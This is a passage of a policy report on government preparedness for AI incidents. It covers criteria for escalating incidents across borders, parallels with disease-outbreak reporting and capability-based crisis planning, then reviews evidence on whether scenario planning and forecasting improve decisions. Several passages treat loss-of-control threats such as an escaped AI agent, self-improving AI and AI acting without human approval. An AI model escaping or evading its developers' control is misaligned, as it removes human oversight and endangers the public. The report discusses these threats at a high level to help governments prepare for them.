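| 5. Severity | Does any type of harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate or alert |
| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible damage in one country affect others? | Escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Could a severe harm that someone narrowly averted occur in other developers' systems or other countries? | Alert |

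The third criterion can be met even if no harm has occurred, whereas under SB 53 the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft usually cannot see what the thieves do next, so it may learn of the harm too late for anyone to prevent it.

For the fourth criterion, the assessor looks back 30 days for incidents with the same technical cause, such as a shared model. The period is 60 days for similar uses of different systems and 90 days for similar behaviour by different models, because these patterns take longer to notice.

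### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an Irish company sells hospitals an AI agent that writes dosing instructions for nurses. After a faulty update, some doses are too high. Eleven patients in Ireland need extra treatment but recover. Hospitals in eight other countries use the same version.

The agent's records show that it wrote the wrong doses, so AI was a cause. The rules also cover hospitals. The company can still switch the agent off, and the incident involves neither weapons nor theft, so nothing triggers immediate escalation. Another Irish hospital reported the same fault two weeks earlier, so the assessor treats the two incidents as one. The combined harm reaches level 3, which is too low to escalate on severity.

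The assessor escalates because of the sixth criterion. Nobody has confirmed harm abroad, but foreign hospitals' records already contain wrong instructions, and nurses there are following them. The harm is still spreading and crosses borders, and containing it requires action in other countries because only those hospitals can correct their records.

If the company could withdraw every instruction itself, the result would be an alert. The outcome therefore depends on a technical detail that the company knows but the Irish health ministry may not.

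### What the tests revealed

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best for single, severe events, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code.

They worked less well for harm that builds up gradually. In January 2026, users of xAI's Grok created up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour of real people, some of them children, without their consent. The paper puts the combined severity at 3 in its test results and at 4 to 5 in its discussion. Only the higher rating would trigger escalation on severity, which starts at level 4. The case escalated anyway because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations.

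The team is also inconsistent about military AI. The second criterion excludes no field, but the team discarded a case about Israeli targeting systems as out of scope, despite estimating its severity at 5.

Two of the criteria seem too broad if assessors apply them literally. Confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation however small the harm is, so a chatbot that gives bad tax advice in France and Belgium would qualify. Under the question about control, any incident involving an open-weight model could escalate immediately, because the model's developer can never shut down every copy.

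Some harms would also always meet the sixth criterion. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating only when such a rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. If governments accepted 7 users in 10,000 as the baseline and set the limit at 9, a rise to 10 would trigger escalation. But someone would have to decide that 7 is acceptable, and each company currently decides this for itself.

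These problems support the team's main conclusion that escalation rules depend on definitions and data that mostly don't exist yet. Assessors need measurable definitions of legal terms such as "serious harm to a person's health", a severity scale that covers psychological harm, and access to information that companies now keep private.

### How countries report disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which apply to 196 countries, use a much shorter test. A national office assesses whether an event seriously affects public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread internationally, or could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the event meets at least two of these four criteria, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). Countries must always report four diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Gomez and colleagues see this list as the clearest precedent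 for their immediate triggers.

Under the amended text published by the Council of the European Union, countries must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. A slow assessment therefore still delays the warning, but a country does not have to know the cause before it notifies. The dosing error would quickly meet a similar test for AI, because the fault is unexpected and could spread.

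In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues had an investigator apply the test to 175 past events, using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The test caught 44 of these but also flagged 80 of the other 129, so almost two thirds of the notifications would have been false alarms.

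The investigator and the experts agreed on whether an event was serious only about half the time, but they agreed on international spread in 81 percent of cases. This suggests that an AI test should not rely heavily on severity, though spread can be hard to establish too. For example, most confirmed cases of psychological harm from chatbots come from the United States, even though people use the same chatbots worldwide.

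The WHO can tolerate false alarms in notifications because its director-general decides separately whether to declare an international emergency. Under the AI criteria, an incident can lead straight to mobilising several governments, so a false alarm does more harm. A better design would set a low threshold for notifying other governments and a higher one for joint action.

The health system also specifies who must act. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* assigns notification to one office. That office obtains the health ministry's approval and informs the WHO within 24 hours when a case of a listed disease is confirmed. It may discuss a strongly suspected case before laboratory tests confirm it. Gomez and colleagues leave such responsibilities for later work, so their criteria cover when a government should escalate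 but not whom it should call or what the recipient must do.

### Do disputes over thresholds block action?

Mengesha and colleagues cite climate negotiations as a precedent for governments arguing about a threshold instead of acting.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten players had to contribute enough poker chips to prevent a loss for everyone. When players knew that they needed 150 chips, 80 percent of groups succeeded. When the number could be anything from 145 to 155, 40 percent succeeded, and with a range of 140 to 160, every group failed.

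In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, players began with a very uncertain threshold and received more precise information about it halfway through. Cooperation improved when the new information placed the threshold within 10 percent of its expected value, though not reliably. Information that placed it within 30 percent did not help.

But the players could not choose the threshold, just as governments cannot choose the temperature at which an ice sheet collapses. Governments can choose the threshold for escalating an AI incident and set it at an exact number. They may still disagree about measurements, especially if the rule uses a vague term such as "severe". Hurlstone and colleagues also report that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. The experiments therefore support making thresholds precise more than they support having none.

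### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues instead propose capability-based planning, which defence planners already use. They apply the principles of robust decision making to identify government capabilities that would help in many AI crises. They list 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use.

The scenarios cover four threat classes, each with three yes-or-no axes:

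| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI repeatedly improved itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological threats | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the AI? |
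| Cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. The library is slightly smaller, and the paper gives its size as 28 in one place and 29 in another. Covering the combinations systematically is meant to prevent bias like that in an American set of national planning scenarios, where 12 of the 15 involved terrorism. Some bias remains because the team chose the classes and axes, and preferred the more severe scenario when several fitted the same combination.

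Raters then judge each capability in each scenario, starting with three yes-or-no gates. A capability is applicable if the scenario creates a need for it, deployable if a competent government could improvise it in time, and necessary if the response would fail without it. Raters also score effectiveness and externalities from 1 to 3. Externalities are the downsides of using the capability, from ordinary spending (1) to severe or lasting harm to other people (3).

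The no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing too much damage:

no-regret score = number of scenarios where the capability is applicable, effectiveness ≥ 2 and externalities ≤ 2

The ratings in the next table are invented. Each pair gives effectiveness first and externalities second, and a dash means the capability is not applicable. The decisive-only rule requires an effectiveness of 3 and externalities of at most 2.

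| Capability | Escaped AI agent | Engineered virus | Attack on power grid | Rigged election | No-regret score | Decisive-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene a crisis team | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Shut down one AI system | 3, 2 | – | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Disconnect a whole data centre | 3, 3 | – | 3, 3 | – | 0 | 0 |

The crisis team ranks first under the no-regret rule because it helps a little everywhere. It scores zero under the decisive-only rule, where shutting down one system ranks first. Disconnecting a data centre scores zero under both rules because hospitals and banks may depend on it. A government that feared losing control of AI more than it feared disruption might ignore those externalities, and disconnecting the data centre would then tie for first on decisiveness.

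"No-regret" has a weaker meaning here than usual, as it does in the Ottawa workshop's report. The rule also does not account for price. A capability whose only downside is financial cost has the lowest level of externalities, however large that cost is, so a very expensive capability can outrank a cheap one.

### The pilot and its limits

Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves, covering only 13 of the 65 capabilities and rating each at most twice. They treat the results as an illustration. Most decision rules ranked the capabilities in a similar order, with institutional mobilisation and joint international action at the top. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could begin preparing before deciding which risks mattered most to it.

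The rankings are similar partly because of how the team defined the rules. Four of the five require an effectiveness of at least 2, so the same capabilities tend to qualify under each. The order changed under the decisive-only rule, which requires a 3. Containing deployed AI systems came first, qualifying in 32 percent of scenarios, while institutional mobilisation qualified in only 4 percent. Mobilising institutions would also be expected to help in most emergencies.

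The raters thought governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what was needed and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control but only 36 percent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can do more.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. A government that developed only the five top-ranked capabilities might therefore fail in its response. For these scenarios, planners should probably compare whole packages of capabilities.

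The method also leaves out some of the disagreement that motivated it. Raters judge a capability on the assumption that a well-meaning government already knows it should use that capability and has agreed to do so, but in a real incident ministers might still be arguing about whether the crisis had begun.

### Why capabilities still need thresholds

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not specify triggers. Governments can take some simple steps without them, such as naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking that it can reach AI companies and foreign regulators at night. Chatham House similarly argues that improvising everything would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and that options prepared in advance would let states act faster.

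Expensive or dangerous capabilities need one threshold for building them and another for using them. If a team that can disconnect data centres takes 18 months to recruit and train, the first threshold must be reached at least 18 months before the team is needed. The law must also specify when the team may act. Otherwise, an official might shut down a company on weak evidence or wait for certainty while an agent spreads. The developer's loss of control, from the third escalation criterion, could be the condition for using the team.

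The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) argues that incident monitoring gives governments the evidence they need to refine and enforce red lines for AI.

Thresholds also depend on capabilities. Under the sixth criterion, an assessor has to judge whether the affected country can cope, which is hard to establish during a crisis. The health regulations address this by requiring countries to report every year on 15 capacities, using 35 indicators. No such system exists for AI, but Mengesha and colleagues' list could help governments decide what to report, once more people have rated it.

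### What states would have to share

To escalate AI incidents jointly, countries need a common definition of an incident and a common severity scale. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers a starting point with 29 reporting criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws.

Governments would also have to pool reports that look unimportant on their own. If regulators in France, Kenya and Japan each learned of one minor fault in the same week, none would escalate it. They could discover a common cause only if all three recorded the model version, the type of fault and the date in the same way. Companies could contribute totals and trends without handing over private conversations or their models.

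Company data would not be enough to identify hostile campaigns. Gomez and colleagues examined four linked incidents in an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence. Three of the incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected them, in some cases years later, long after even the 90-day period had ended. States would need a way to share intelligence findings and reopen old cases. Scenario libraries are easier to share than intelligence findings because they describe threats without revealing secret sources.

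A country may hesitate to report an incident that could damage its own AI industry. Edelstein and colleagues note that political and economic considerations often influence the reporting of disease outbreaks. Aviation reduces a similar problem by separating accident investigations from decisions about blame. An AI agreement could do the same and leave liability to the courts.

There is some political basis for an agreement. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that Chinese rules and American state laws both require companies to report serious incidents, and suggests a standard definition. But the deadlines differ. California allows 15 days and New York about 72 hours, while the health regulations allow 24 hours after assessment. A forum for negotiating common rules already exists, since the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought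 together all 193 member states in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Governments could start with the three immediate triggers, which do not require a severity scale, and each name an office to receive reports. Loss of control is probably the easiest of the three to agree on, because an escaped system could threaten every country. Model theft is harder, because the government that should receive the warning might also be the main suspect.

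## Evidence on whether scenarios improve decisions

Governments and research groups publish AI scenarios on the assumption that working through them leads to better decisions, but researchers have seldom tested this. Frith and Tapinos (2020) observe in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most writing on scenario planning explains how to do it and asserts that it works. Published success stories are common. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* cites one, which it calls anecdotal, in which managers at the delivery company UPS decided to invest in retail locations because of a scenario. UPS might have done so anyway, and a company that lost money after a scenario exercise has little reason to publicise it. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such stories extremely weak scientific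 evidence.

### Why detailed stories seem likelier

In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Some students saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a possible cause. The researchers gave similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

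| Group | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two powers suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

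Mentioning the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' average estimate, even though an outcome can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause at all.

The forecasters saw only one version of each question, so none contradicted themselves. But people also make this mistake when they see both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second answer. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, only 29 percent of another group made the equivalent mistake. The link between age and heart attacks had apparently made the longer description persuasive, and scenario writers provide such links throughout a story.

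Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probability.

### Probabilities that add up to 158 percent

Imagining several futures does not necessarily improve forecasts. Econlib (2006), an economics website, describes exercises in which the political psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts imagine ways Canada could break up and ways Japan's economy could develop. Beforehand, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. After the Canadian exercise, the average total was 158 percent. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that did not happen. Open-minded specialists in the subject made the largest errors, although open-minded experts usually forecast better than those committed to one theory.

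An error of this size could change a decision. The labour ministry's retraining centre was worth building if the chance of mass layoffs was above 40 percent. If a scenario exercise inflated every estimate by 58 percent, a forecaster who began at 30 percent would end at 47 percent, and the ministry would build the centre. The ministry could correct a uniform error by dividing each estimate by 1.58, but a vivid scenario may inflate some estimates much more than others, and then no single divisor would work.

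Training might prevent the mistake. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to consider more possible futures and to keep the total of their probabilities within 100 percent. The probability course taught them to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

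The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = sum over all outcomes of (forecast − result)²

The outcome that happens is coded as 1 and the others as 0, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

In the first year, scenario training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. For people working alone, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). Working in a team often made a bigger difference than training. In a question's last week, untrained people scored 0.31 alone and 0.22 in teams. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year.

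The tournament is good evidence that learning to use scenarios can improve forecasts slightly. But its questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, whereas most AI scenarios look several years ahead.

### Experiments that found benefits

A review in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found contradictory evidence on whether scenario planning reduces overconfidence, which is a common reason for recommending it. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios, though this is an improvement only if their original ranges were too narrow. Schoemaker's study had no control group. A 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek did have one, and it found that psychology students became more confident in their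 long-range forecasts after using scenarios.

The evidence is somewhat better on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. A minister might approve a scheme described as saving 90 percent of jobs but reject the same scheme described as losing 10 percent. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias. It also had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional strategy tools, though Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated their own decisions.

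Phadnis and colleagues tested experts on real decisions in three workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next 30 years. The experts included company heads, transport executives and government planners. They gave their opinions before seeing any scenario, again after working through one, and again after discussing all of them.

In the first two workshops, experts changed more than half their judgements after discussing all the scenarios, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At an ocean port, for example, it averaged 81 percent both before and after.

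The direction of change depended on which scenario an expert had worked through. When a group at the port found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47 percent for all investments. When the group found an investment wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall. This result is partly circular, because the experts whose opinions changed had also voted on which investments were useful. Even so, a ministry that shows its officials only AI 2027 should expect them to favour policies suited to a very fast transition.

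In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between investment strategies that ranged from building specific projects to setting aside money for later decisions. After the experts had seen several scenarios, the share of choices for specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65 to 50 percent, while the share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 percent. Adaptive pathways depend on this willingness to keep options open, though doing so is a poor choice for slow projects such as European data centres.

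None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion with colleagues might have produced some of these changes without any scenarios. The study also measured whether opinions changed, not whether they improved. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found that participants in four companies moved towards more intuitive decision-making. That is a doubtful benefit, since the forecasters in Istanbul did badly when they relied on intuition.

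Scenarios may also have the least effect on people who are confident in their views. After working through one scenario, experts at the port changed 37 percent of the judgements they had been certain of, compared with 71 percent of all judgements. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, found something similar in a business simulation that players could win only by changing strategy. Imagining different futures for the industry helped players switch, but it helped less if they had done very well with the old strategy. An agency with a long record of successful regulation might therefore need more than a scenario workshop to accept that AI has made its approach obsolete.

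### Scenarios compared with forecasts

Officials who don't use scenarios will probably use forecasts, so comparing the two is especially useful. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and great uncertainty. Participants used a computer tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to the scenario group's attention to the worst cases.

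Whether those choices were better depends on the goal. A robust strategy may achieve less in the most likely future, and someone who can tolerate an occasional bad year might reasonably prefer a strategy with better average results. Lempert also helped develop robust decision making, so a replication by researchers with no stake in that method would be useful.

A more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better decision. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows this with classic examples from fisheries, where choosing the model with the best statistical score sometimes led to worse real-world results.

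Suppose a ministry releases emergency money whenever the chance of a surge in layoffs next month exceeds 40 percent, and one surge occurs during the year. One forecaster gives a 2 percent chance every month. Another gives 30 percent in the eleven quiet months and 70 percent before the surge. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.16 against 0.18, because the second's forecasts are too high in the quiet months. But only the second would have led the ministry to release the money before the surge. The ministry should therefore also judge forecasters by what would have happened if it had acted on their forecasts.

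### What the RAND survey recommends

In the 2026 RAND survey of forecasting and scenario analysis for AGI, Sarma and colleagues conclude that the methods are immature. They note that few AGI forecasts have reached their target dates, so nobody knows how far to trust the forecasters. Researchers also lack tests that companies cannot game and continuous information about what the newest models can do. They add that independent teams have not checked the most influential models of AI progress.

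Different descriptions of the same milestone can also shift experts' estimates of its date by 10 to 15 years. Clearer definitions would remove only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations. Three are about using forecasts and five about getting better information, such as through independent checks of influential models and monitoring more often than once a year. They advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and to link both forecasts and scenarios to specific choices. A minister who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether any policy would change that chance. They therefore want forecasters to estimate how AI would develop under different investments,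 strategies or diplomatic agreements.

Sarma and colleagues expect that senior officials will have to organise efforts to combine forecasts with planning, because departments rarely do so on their own initiative. Their advice is sensible, but they based it on a synthesis of existing work and did not test whether departments that follow it make better decisions.

### Putting probabilities on signposts

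A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. It can turn a signpost into a reason to act. Suppose the labour ministry's forecasters see a 25 percent chance of mass layoffs in call centres, too low to justify the retraining centre. As a signpost, they choose AI systems handling half of all customer calls unaided by the middle of 2027. They think this is 80 percent likely if mass layoffs are coming and 20 percent likely if they are not. If the signpost appears, the new chance of layoffs is:

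(0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 57 percent

This chance is above the ministry's 40 percent threshold, so the ministry should build. If the signpost does not appear, the chance falls to about 8 percent.

Planners can also use the calculation to identify poor signposts. If reaching half of all calls were 80 percent likely with mass layoffs and 70 percent likely without them, seeing it happen would raise the estimated chance of layoffs only to 28 percent. The ministry would have spent money watching an indicator that could not change its decision. Useful signposts are events that are likely in one scenario and unlikely in the others.

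Signposts can also be scored earlier than a question about 2030. A series of questions about the next six months would soon show which forecasters deserved attention. Mellers and colleagues included some conditional questions in their tournament, so the format is workable.

Forecasts of what will happen if a government adopts a particular policy are harder to use. A government is more likely to build a retraining centre when layoffs already look likely, so forecasters may expect more layoffs if it builds one, even though the centre would not cause them. The government can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to assume that it chose its policy by lottery. It also can't score most of these forecasts, because if it compares four policies and adopts one, nobody will learn whether the forecasts for the other three were right.

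### Why some planners refuse to give probabilities

One argument against using probabilities is that experts may have no sound basis for them. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts often give invalid probabilities when they lack background data or feedback on their earlier judgements. Both are scarce for advanced AI.

Expertise can still improve some long-range forecasts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, Tetlock and co-authors scored political forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon, but vanished when they assumed a nuclear war. Similarly, an AI expert might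 be able to forecast the supply of computing power but not how voters will react to unemployment.

Planners also worry that readers will ignore any scenario with a low probability. A 5 percent chance of losing control of AI would justify expensive precautions, but a busy minister might stop reading after the scenario with a 60 percent chance.

Forecasters also cannot give a detailed story a useful probability. The British government's scales allow so many combinations that 2030 will almost certainly not match any one scenario exactly. Forecasters can more sensibly estimate the chance of a range of outcomes, such as unemployment above 8 percent.

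Readers still supply their own numbers when a scenario leaves them out. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which people assigned values to extreme outcomes. One group considered "probable" outcomes, another "plausible" ones and a third "surprising" ones. The first two groups gave much the same values, while the third gave more extreme ones. Many readers apparently don't distinguish plausible from probable, although scenario writers often insist on the difference. Asking for surprising outcomes may be a better way to get people to consider extremes.

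A reasonable compromise is to write and discuss the scenarios without numbers, then ask for a probability only where a decision depends on one. Even then, the labour ministry only needs to know whether the chance of layoffs is above 40 percent. Forecasters who disagree about whether it is 55 or 65 percent may still agree about that.

### Influence on policy

The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on how scenarios perform. It found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence anyone if their information is irrelevant, if the people concerned don't support them, if they are poorly embedded in the organisations meant to use them, or if they ignore how those organisations work.

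New climate scenarios made Dutch officials revise their regulations, but AI scenarios have mostly just attracted attention. The American vice president read AI 2027, but that committed the government to nothing. The OECD's trajectories fed into a report that only gives advice. The British health department adapted the official scenarios but named no policy that changed afterwards. The clearest change was to Plan A, which was revised while it was being written as a story. That is a real use of a scenario, although Plan A was its writers' own proposal and not a government's.

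To show that a scenario changed a policy, a department would need a dated draft from before the exercise, a record of the problem the scenario revealed, and a revised version that fixes it. A citation in the final document isn't enough, because officials may add one to support a decision they have already made.

A government could also run an experiment by randomly choosing 10 of 20 policy teams to use scenarios now, having the others wait three months, and asking reviewers who don't know which teams used scenarios to judge both sets of plans. Twenty teams might be too few. If six of the ten teams using scenarios made a major improvement and only two of the waiting teams did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Several governments could get a clearer answer by running the same trial and combining their results.

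### When a scenario changes what it describes

A widely read scenario may affect the events it describes. Sarma and colleagues observe that a few influential models already shape expectations about AI in research, industry and government. Investors who read a convincing account of an AI-driven crash might sell their shares and help cause it. Other news might also make prices fall on the day of publication, so analysts would have to check whether shares in the companies named in the scenario fell further than shares in similar companies it left out.

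A warning can also prevent what it describes. If AI 2027 persuaded governments to slow AI down, its dates would be wrong partly because of its own influence. Forecasters can allow for this by stating their policy assumptions, as the AI Futures Project did when it assumed no slowdown. If governments then impose limits, the original forecast can no longer be scored, and forecasters have to make a new one that accounts for them.
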